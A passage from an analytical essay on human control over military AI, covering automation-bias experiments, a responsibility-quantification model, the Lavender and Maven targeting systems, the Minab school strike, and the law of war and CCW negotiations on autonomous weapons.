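Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted errors, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group in 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also switched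 almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the comparison group switched about equally often for both.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The gap persisted after statistical adjustment for this difference and for background in AI, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. However, the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were volunteers from a single course.

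The study also reports "algorithm aversion", or rejection of correct advice, in about 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's. These figures are probably inflated. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine, 236 cadets would produce about 524 rounds, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues count. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and had nothing to change.

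Cadets are still training to be officers, and the paper calls for similar experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers. A survey of this kind would differ from combat even if experienced air-defence crews took it. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, so the survey did not reproduce the fatigue of a night on watch. Their mistakes could not kill anyone, and each cadet worked alone, so none had to contradict a captain.

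Two features of the design probably make automation bias look rarer than it is. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an operator usually sees the machine's label first. The researchers also randomised whether the advice was correct, so it was wrong about half the time, while operators come to trust a real system because it is nearly always right. The experiment covers only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. The mistake on the Gettysburg was closer to an error of omission, since the crew received no alert that IFF had failed.

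### Measuring the supervisor's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a supervisor contributes. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. Let Y be the machine's classification of a contact (target or not) and Z be what finally happens (attack or no attack). The human's share of causal responsibility is

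Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether an attack will happen, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. The human's share is 0 if knowing the classification removes all of the uncertainty and 1 if it removes none.

Suppose a system examines 100 contacts and marks 10 of them as targets. One supervisor approves all ten and attacks nothing else. Anyone who knows the machine's classification then knows the outcome, so

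H(Z) ≈ 0.469, H(Z|Y) = 0, Resp(Z) = 0

The supervisor has pressed the button ten times and contributed nothing of their own.

A second supervisor refuses four of the ten, correctly, because they are civilian vehicles. Attacks now follow 6 contacts in 100. For the 90 unmarked contacts the outcome is still certain, but for the 10 marked ones it is a 60:40 matter:

H(Z) = −0.06 log₂ 0.06 − 0.94 log₂ 0.94 ≈ 0.327

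H(Z|Y) = 0.1 × (−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.097

Resp(Z) ≈ 0.097 / 0.327 ≈ 0.30

Even a supervisor who overrules 40% of the machine's proposals gets a share of only 0.30, mainly because the machine has already settled the other 90 contacts. Douer and Meyer conclude that human responsibility is often low even when people perform major functions, so a general policy of keeping a human in the loop is misleading.

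The calculation supports their warning about the first supervisor, but 0.30 is too low a score for the second, who prevented every wrong attack. A third supervisor who refused four of the ten proposals at random would also score 0.30, because the formula ignores whether the refusals are right. It also gives 0 to someone who checks each proposal carefully and always finds the machine correct. The formula measures influence on the outcome, which is necessary but not sufficient for meaningful control.

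The model helps explain why weak control need not come from laziness. Douer and Meyer assume a rational supervisor who knows how reliable the machine is and weighs the harm of each kind of mistake. This supervisor should lean towards attack when a good machine reports a target, so the human share tends to shrink as the machine improves. They also assume that the human has a separate source of information, such as a camera where the machine uses radar. Without one, a rational supervisor may have no basis for disagreeing, and the Patriot crews were often close to that position. The Gettysburg's crew did not know how reliable their machine was, as the model assumes, because they thought a broken system was working. The model also leaves out time pressure.

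### Whether training and better displays can restore control

E-International Relations argues that armies have set a standard of weak human control by using air defence systems for decades without anyone debating how much control the operators should have. Once everyone is used to this practice, diplomats will find it harder to agree on a stricter rule. The article cites a count of at least 154 weapon systems in use with autonomous features that support targeting. It adds that fatal accidents have not led anyone to question the use of the Patriot.

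That last point is overstated. The Defense Science Board criticised how the army operated the Patriot, and recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more oversight. After the Gettysburg shooting, the Navy began 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting its combat software, The War Zone reports. But both institutions were reacting to the loss of their own aircraft. The problems the panel named in its 2005 summary, unreliable identification and poor data sharing, also contributed to the Gettysburg shooting almost twenty years later, in a different service with newer equipment, so the pessimists are right at least that militaries can go a long time without fixing a known weakness.

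The case for training is based partly on the West Point results, which are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of training. Training together probably matters as much as training about AI. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little integrated training among the causes, along with a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they see a mistake. An official in the strike group told investigators that the ships' joint exercise had lasted two days and left no time to repeat anything that failed.

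Research cited by Kahn and colleagues favours displays that make people question the machine's output and verify it independently. Adding explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow may increase misplaced trust. A display that asks operators for their own judgement before showing the machine's, as the surveys did, is worth trying, though during an attack operators may not have the seconds this takes. A warning that IFF had stopped working would take almost no time, and it would have corrected the Gettysburg crew's central false belief.

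Teaching crews to be suspicious of automated systems can also be dangerous. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Supervisors need to know when to doubt the system, and this is harder to teach than general suspicion.

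The Defense Science Board also recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which would leave the supervisor less to do in the final seconds. A battery that treats everything in such a corridor as friendly is less likely to shoot down a returning jet, even if IFF fails and the crew is exhausted. But the enemy may learn where the corridor is and send a missile down it, so commanders would have to keep moving it and make sure every pilot and battery crew knew where it was.

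## AI systems that propose targets

The crew of the Gettysburg had to judge aircraft that appeared on its screens, whereas an officer who uses AI targeting support starts from a list that software helped compile. Other people have already decided how high a person or building must score to be listed, and sometimes how many civilians a strike may kill.

### From raw data to an approved strike

Systems differ, but the work generally goes like this:

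1. Software merges records from many sources, such as satellite images, phone data and old intelligence files, and links those that seem to concern the same person or place.
2. A model compares each person or object with known examples and gives it a score for how closely it resembles them.
3. Someone sets a threshold, the score above which a person or object becomes a proposed target.
4. The software lists everything above the threshold, often in ranked order.
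5. Analysts review the items on the list.
6. A commander weighs the expected civilian harm, approves or refuses the attack, and assigns a weapon.

A score of 90 out of 100 can be read as a 90% chance that someone is a fighter only if somebody has checked how many people with that score really were fighters. The scores also depend on how people labelled the training examples. If they counted police officers as fighters, the model will tend to give police officers high scores.

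Some invented numbers show how much depends on the threshold. Suppose 2,000 fighters and 98,000 civilians live in a district, and the army can choose between a strict threshold and a loose one:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 1,200 (60% of them) | 1,600 (80%) |
| Civilians on the list | 98 (0.1% of them) | 980 (1%) |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 8% | 38% |

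Loosening the threshold adds 400 fighters and 882 civilians to the list. If reviewers then caught half of the mistakes, 490 civilians would remain, five times as many as on the strict list without review. Reviewers would have to catch 90% of the mistakes to bring the number of civilians back to the strict list's level.

A limit on civilian deaths can also settle a case before the officer sees it. Suppose a suspected fighter is at home with nine relatives. An officer whose limit is five has to refuse the strike, while one whose limit is fifteen may approve it, even if both have the same information about the house.

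### What +972 Magazine reported about Lavender

The most detailed public account of such a system in use is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with its Israeli sister publication Local Call. It relies on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

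According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

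The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the militant groups have no women in their ranks. This check would have caught some cases in which Lavender had wrongly marked a woman, but none in which it had marked a civilian man. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". In Douer and Meyer's terms, his share of the responsibility would be close to zero.

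B. said that his unit lowered its threshold for attacking on days without enough targets, and that superiors shouted at them to find more. When the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data itself included civil defence workers.

Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. B. recalled that the limit later fell to five, then rose again. He said the limit of five made attacking "really difficult" because a whole family at home was too many. If he is right, lowering the limit blocked strikes that the same officers would otherwise have approved. For comparison, the magazine cites the American general Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic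 State, who said in 2021 that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

Some of the alleged errors came from outdated information. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person came home, so that aircraft could bomb the house. Sometimes the person had left before the bomb fell, and nobody had checked. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

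The Gospel, also known by its Hebrew name Habsora, proposes buildings instead of people as targets. The Conversation relays an earlier +972 report that the system generates targets "almost automatically". The Israeli military has itself published information about the Gospel. The investigation gives no error rate or review time for it.

### The Israeli military's denial

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that it has no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of people it may attack. It said that analysts must check each target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm from each strike. It also said that most of its munitions are precision-guided.

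Much of this describes what IDF directives require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the directives, as the Gettysburg's crew ignored some of its own procedures. The claim that no system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. Israeli media had covered the lecture at the time. In it, he described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it was first used in May 2021. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but stressed that people make the final decisions.

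It is therefore fairly well established that the Israeli military built software of this type before the war, but the list of 37,000, the 10% error rate and the 20 seconds still rest on anonymous testimony. The officers also disagree about dates. One said mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war. Others said the approval to adopt the lists came about two weeks in, and that the lists grew for weeks after that, so it is unclear how many people the army killed because of the approval.

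*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to the military using AI for speed more than accuracy, though it notes that nobody can fully test claims about the systems without access to them. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

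### A 10% error rate on a list of 37,000

If the reported figures are right, the number of people wrongly on the list was

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

The multiplication is valid because the 10% came from a sample of people whom Lavender had already marked. The 1% in the earlier example of tanks and cars was a false-alarm rate, and Lavender's false-alarm rate would have looked tiny. The 3,700 people were about 0.16% of the roughly 2.27 million other people in Gaza, so a defender of the software could truthfully say that it cleared more than 99.8% of those who had no link to Hamas.

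The figure of 3,700 is a rough estimate. A sample of 300 with 10% errors is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 13%, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil government, so some of the people counted as correctly identified may not have been fighters. The error rate would probably have risen whenever the army lowered the threshold. The figure is also not a death toll, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and many of those who died in the strikes were relatives or neighbours who were never on it.

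A list this long also limits how well anyone can review it. Twenty officers working eight hours a day could check 37,000 names in less than a day and a half at 20 seconds per name, but they would need about 230 days at one hour per name. An army that wants to attack the whole list within weeks has to accept a quick check or find hundreds more analysts. One officer defended the quick check by saying that in war nobody has time to build a case against every junior militant.

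### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence from many sources and process possible targets faster. During the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, says Maven and Claude together helped generate and prioritise targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans approved the strikes, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news.

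On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Other reports put the number of children killed at 123.

Nine months later the Pentagon had still not published its findings. ABC Color reports that Washington had not acknowledged responsibility, although Cooper had linked the impact to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives in May. The only public finding by an official body came in September from a UN fact-finding mission. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and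 in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

Most public information about AI's part in the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials who described the Pentagon's internal review to Bloomberg. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the officials blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and too much reliance on AI. The review may be incomplete. CNN's Zachary Cohen reported that commanders held off for months on ordering a standard third stage of analysis, in which intelligence analysts would examine all the relevant imagery.

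### Old data, the model, the review or the tempo

The old data is the best documented cause. The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but NPR (2026) found from satellite images that a wall separated the two by 2016. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. Later reviews of the building did not correct that database. This is another case of the dispersed information that Watts describes.

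There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or picked out the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argued in March that the site had probably been on a target list that Centcom built over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Former military leaders told Semafor that people would normally also review such targets in the day or two before a strike. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Those figures have little bearing on Minab, where the building was already in the database as a military site.

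Semafor's account leaves open whether people used the software properly. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. When it flagged nothing, they had no particular reason to check again. The Gettysburg's crew made much the same mistake when it assumed that the ship's identification system was working.

A separate review by the teams that mapped where civilians live and work might have caught the error, but the officials said that no member of those teams reviewed the site. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration had ended the programme behind this work in 2025. Current and former officials told her that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Their claim is plausible in this case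 because the school operated openly and recent images showed what it was, though some of them may have been defending their own work.

The pace of the strikes left little time for a last chance to find the error. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped staff prepare targets in minutes, which had taken hours in earlier wars. The New York Times (2026) notes that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war. But the school was a fixed building, and the analyst's note was almost seven years old when the missiles hit, so the military had years before the war to correct the database.

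The old data put the school at risk, and limited review and haste let the mistake through. AI seems to have contributed mainly by making that haste possible and by giving staff the false impression that something had checked the records. This interpretation relies on anonymous accounts of an unpublished report, and the report itself could change it.

### A clearer picture or a more confident list

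The argument for targeting software is strongest for the kind of problem that led to the strike on the school. No analyst can read every database, but software can compare millions of records without fatigue. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automated cross-checks against public services such as Google Maps, which could flag a suspected base that is now a school for a person to review. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies.

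Software may also be steadier than soldiers. B. told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument that software could reduce the influence of revenge, but a much weaker argument that it is accurate, since a consistent procedure applied to a badly labelled list still produces wrong targets. B. also said the machine's coldness "made it easier", which could be as much a danger as a benefit.

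Critics object that a list of targets doesn't show how uncertain each entry is. A person who shares a name with a militant can receive the same score as a militant, and a building an analyst last checked properly ten years ago can appear beside one a drone filmed that morning. Summers adds that lawfulness is only part of a targeting decision. In British doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise, since a lawful strike might still, for instance, split a coalition. He wants governments to redesign oversight for faster systems and agree now on which judgements people must continue to make.

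Both sides describe real effects, but how an army uses the time the software saves matters more. Suppose preparing a target used to take three hours and now takes five minutes. For 1,000 targets, that saves about 2,900 hours of staff work. Spending ten minutes per target checking a recent satellite image would take only 167 of those hours, and could well have saved the school. According to the available accounts, the Israeli and American militaries used most of the saved time to attack more targets. Palantir's new function will help only if staff treat it as an extra check. If they rely on it to find every outdated record, they may look at fewer images themselves, and will again depend on someone having entered the right information in a database the software can read.

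## What the law of war requires

The same rules bind an officer who approves a strike from a software-generated list and a commander who releases a munition over a valley. Most of them are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to it, but lawyers generally regard its main rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state. The protocol does not mention autonomous weapons or human control over them, but its rules about what an attacker must find out and foresee determine how much of war's unpredictability a commander may lawfully accept.

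### Five articles and one munition

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Reviewers could therefore approve a loitering munition for use against warships but forbid it where lorries share the road with its targets. The review is only as reliable as the test results, and it covers only the software that the reviewers saw. The protocol doesn't specify whether software that engineers retrain every week to keep up with new decoys becomes a new weapon, needing a new review, with each version.

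Article 48 contains the rule of distinction. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An air-defence vehicle qualifies by its nature. A civilian bus can qualify by its use while it carries soldiers, but it normally stops qualifying when it returns to civilian use. A target profile made of shapes and heat signatures can identify a type of object but can rarely show how someone is using it.

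Article 52 also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a house or a school is serving a military purpose to presume that it is not. The munition's software measures doubt only as a match score, so whoever sets the threshold decides in advance how much doubt is acceptable.

Article 41 protects a crew that climbs out of its vehicle with raised hands, because they have clearly surrendered. The vehicle is still a military objective, even when it is empty, so the munition could hit a lawful target and kill the protected crew.

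Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, or uses a method or means of combat whose effects "cannot be limited" as the protocol requires. A commander who saw air-defence vehicles in the valley last night and sends the munition to find them arguably has a specific objective in mind. This would be much harder to argue for a commander who released the munition over a whole province in case there were military targets there. Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality.

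Article 57 covers precautions, including the choice of weapon, and it constrains autonomous weapons the most. If the commander has a second munition with a working video link that would do the job as well with less risk to the villagers, Article 57 may require using it.

An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The munition has no link when the refugees enter the valley, so this doesn't become apparent to anyone. On a narrow reading, nobody has broken the rule. But an army could then escape the duty to cancel by buying weapons without links, so it seems better to treat the missing link as part of the earlier choice of weapon. No one can recall an artillery shell either, but it lands within a minute or two, while the munition searches for two hours.

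### How much uncertainty the law accepts

The law judges commanders on what they could have known when they decided. The proportionality rule compares two forecasts, the civilian harm that "may be expected" and the military advantage "anticipated". "Feasible" precautions are those practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Several states gave that definition when they ratified the protocol, and the CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons also use it.

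Courts have applied the same approach. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic on one charge, the devastation of northern Norway during his retreat in 1944. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him, but the judges held that the situation as it appeared to him justified his decision. They convicted him of other crimes. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander standard.

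The law excuses many of the errors that Clausewitz attributed to friction. If careful reconnaissance misses a family in a barn and the munition kills them, the commander has probably broken no rule. The excuse is weaker if the munition causes the mistake. A reasonable commander has to learn how the weapon tends to fail, and one who launches it after skimming a brief manual has not made reasonable use of the information available.

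When weapons' errors share a cause, the meaning of "expected" harm is also unclear. In the earlier example of the foggy day, the software works perfectly 99 days in 100 and on the other day would make the weapons attack a hundred civilian vehicles. The average is one wrong attack per search. If "expected" harm means the average, the commander must weigh one destroyed civilian vehicle against the military advantage of each search. If it means harm that will probably happen, the commander can ignore the foggy day. The protocol doesn't specify which reading applies. The average seems fairer, since otherwise an army could ignore any disaster as long as it was unlikely on each occasion.

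The ban on effects that cannot be limited makes no such allowance, and its wording does not include "expected" or "feasible". The usual examples are poisoned wells and contagious diseases, because the attacker cannot stop the harm from spreading. Under the proportionality rule, it can be a defence that the commander could not have known what harm would follow, but a commander who says this about what a weapon might do once released is close to admitting that its effects could not be limited.

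An attacker doesn't have to predict every impact, but the commander must be able to set outer bounds on the harm and rely on them to hold in bad conditions. Artillery shells scatter, but gunners know roughly how far and can keep the whole area where they might land away from a village. A munition with one warhead, searching five square kilometres of freshly checked ground for ten minutes, can cause only one explosion, somewhere in that area, so its effects are limited even though nobody knows which vehicle it will hit. If the commander releases a hundred of the same munitions, with the same error rate, over fifty square kilometres for two hours, they could make a hundred wrong attacks on a foggy day. Because Article 51 covers methods as well as means, the second attack could be unlawful even if the reviewers had rightly approved the munition.

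### What existing law says about human control

Some lawyers and governments hold that these rules already require human control. They argue that the duties in Article 57 fall on the people who plan or decide on attacks, and that a machine cannot owe a duty. In their view, whoever releases the munition must therefore judge for themselves whether the harm would be excessive, and must know enough to do so. The ICRC makes a similar argument.

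The argument shows that a person must make an informed decision to attack, but not that a person must approve each strike. The CCW regulates mines without banning most of them, although nobody approves each explosion. How much control the law requires also depends on what counts as one attack. If every dive is a separate attack, someone has to decide on each, and a munition without a communications link could hardly ever be lawful. The ICRC's view that the attack begins at activation is more permissive because one decision can cover several strikes, but the commander must then foresee all of them.

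Other governments hold that the law requires lawful conduct on the battlefield but lets each state choose how to ensure it. Russia took this position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia called human control important for compliance, but wanted states to choose its form and methods. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. In an example from a US paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019), an operator identifies an enemy surface-to-air missile system and fires a missile at it, and an autonomous function can then carry out the operator's intention more accurately than the operator could alone.

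The American example is a good reason not to treat autonomy as the opposite of control. If a munition did mistake fewer civilian vehicles for targets than a pilot would, the duty to minimise harm under Article 57 would favour using the munition. But the operator in the example has already chosen the target, so the example doesn't help much with a weapon that looks for its own targets.

The law of war does not judge an attack by its results alone. A gunner who fires into a village without checking who is there has broken the duty to verify, even if the shots happen to hit only soldiers. A commander who checks carefully but kills a hidden family probably has not. People can rely on a weapon's good record as evidence when they decide whether to attack, but it doesn't replace their legal duties.

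Austria, the ICRC and many other states want new rules. Austria argued at the September meeting that states need legal clarity, because otherwise a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The ICRC wants to add to the law as well as clarify it. In the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposes two rules:

- A ban on autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, or that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers.
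- A restriction of all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The second rule is needed because a target's military status can change before the weapon finds it. A tank will still be a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of schoolchildren by the afternoon. The ICRC defends the ban on targeting people by arguing that it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of illegal attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that armed groups and criminals could acquire them too.

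Russia replies that it has seen no convincing argument for further prohibitions or restrictions. A flat ban on targeting people would forbid some attacks that existing law allows, such as one on soldiers in a trench line with no civilians for miles. But a commander with ten minutes to decide can check whether a target profile describes a person much more easily than whether an unknown error rate makes the expected harm excessive. Existing law requires the commander to foresee and limit the weapon's effects but does not specify how well, which is the best argument for writing limits down. The case for the ban also relies on moral claims, which the next section examines.

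### The December 2025 text

The experts in Geneva tried to find wording that all sides could accept. Their mandate was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they could write rules without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, records what they had provisionally agreed. It uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". The UN disarmament office (UNODA) page on the talks lists a side event the following September on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

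Revisions to the text weakened the role of control as well as its name. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that a November 2024 version prohibited using these weapons without context-appropriate control and judgement. In the December 2025 version, such control "is needed" and states "should" ensure it.

One firm prohibition is on using an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the degree IHL requires in the particular situation. Article 51 uses only the word "limited", so adding "anticipated" makes the need for foresight explicit. A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. A small warhead has limited effects even if nobody can anticipate whom it will hit, while an army may know that a disease will spread and be unable to stop it. On the natural reading, a weapon that fails either condition is prohibited. The rule refers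 to "the circumstances of their use", so the same munition can be legal over open sea and illegal in a town.

The rule includes the words "as required by IHL", which tie it to existing law. Governments that think existing law requires little foresight can accept the rule without changing anything they do. The rule is still useful because it leads commanders who might otherwise think only about aim to consider what they can foresee.

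The text then lists measures by which states should ensure human control:

- A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
- Effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements.
- No significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself, including through learning in the field.
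- Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

An earlier section described the practical strengths and weaknesses of most of these limits. Almost all of them concern decisions people make before launch. None requires a radio link or a supervisor, because a timer that disables the munition satisfies even the measure on deactivation.

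The attack in the valley could therefore satisfy nearly every item on the list. The commander has set an area, a duration and a target profile of military vehicles. The munition has one warhead, its software does not change, and it disables itself after two hours. But refugees can arrive after twenty minutes. The only word in the list that clearly covers this is "adequately", in the measure on anticipating and controlling effects. If a road runs through the valley and people are fleeing along it, two hours is probably too long to anticipate the effects adequately, and the commander should shorten the search or use a weapon with a link. The text leaves that judgement to the commander and their lawyers.

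Other parts of the text cover the weapon's whole life. States should review a modified weapon if the change significantly affects how it identifies, selects and engages targets, which partly fills the gap in Article 36. But engineers may not know whether a change is significant until they test it. States should also run realistic tests, train operators, and reduce automation bias as much as possible. The text does not cover software that only proposes targets, since a person then selects and engages them. Articles 51 and 57 still apply to such strikes, and the UN mission that examined the attack on the school in Minab treated it as a possible indiscriminate attack without needing a special rule for AI.

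### What changed by September 2026

The GGE officially adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, though Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told states that the report characterised autonomous weapons, set out prohibitions based on IHL, required human control and judgement, and included measures to reduce risk and provisions on accountability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the late cuts and blames them on "certain states, including Russia and the United States".

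| Subject | Text of 18 December 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of human control | Compliance with international law, "in particular IHL" | Compliance with IHL only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
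| Restriction to military objects | Included | Already gone from the July draft |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not mentioned | In the July draft, then removed |

The chair described the purpose of control as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly broader than Human Rights Watch's description. Both are narrower than the December wording. The narrowing matters most for policing and border control, where human rights law limits force much more strictly than the law of war does.

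Drafts differed on whether to include the four terms in the last row. Some participants complained that the December text lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The language had returned by July 2026. Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's working paper. The final report dropped the terms again.

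A weapon is predictable if people can foresee what it will do in given conditions, and reliable if it consistently does what they intend. It is explainable if someone can find out why it selected a target, and traceable if investigators can follow the result back through the data and decisions behind it. The ICRC argued that these requirements, together with the rule on effects that cannot be anticipated and limited, put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

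Removing the words "predictability" and "reliability" may change little in law, because nobody can anticipate the effects of a weapon that is neither predictable nor reliable. The rule itself, paragraph 32 of the July draft, very probably remained, since Turkey still listed that paragraph among the text's obligations on the last day. The chair also said that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

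The other two terms are a greater loss. Suppose thousands of trials show that a recogniser mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a missile launcher, but no engineer can explain why it picks that lorry. A commander can estimate roughly how many errors to expect. After the munition hits a lorry, though, investigators may be unable to tell whether the cause was a fault, a decoy or a badly chosen threshold, and engineers won't know what to fix. The lack of an explanation also affects the decision to launch, because if nobody knows which features of a vehicle the software relies on, nobody can tell whether the valley contains something that will set it off, and figures from the test range may not hold there. Making explainability a strict legal requirement might rule out the more accurate of two weapons, but that is a better reason to qualify the requirement than to leave it out.

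The definition changed too. In the last hours, the chair recorded how states should read it, and the United Nations published an automatic transcript. A system counts as an autonomous weapon if it "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets without intervention, whatever its designers intended. But the definition apparently excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as a group that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the weapon chooses does not count as a specific group.

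This is close to the US directive's distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the international text has the same problem with the missile that finds a different column from the one its crew chose.

### Turkey's reservations and the American directive

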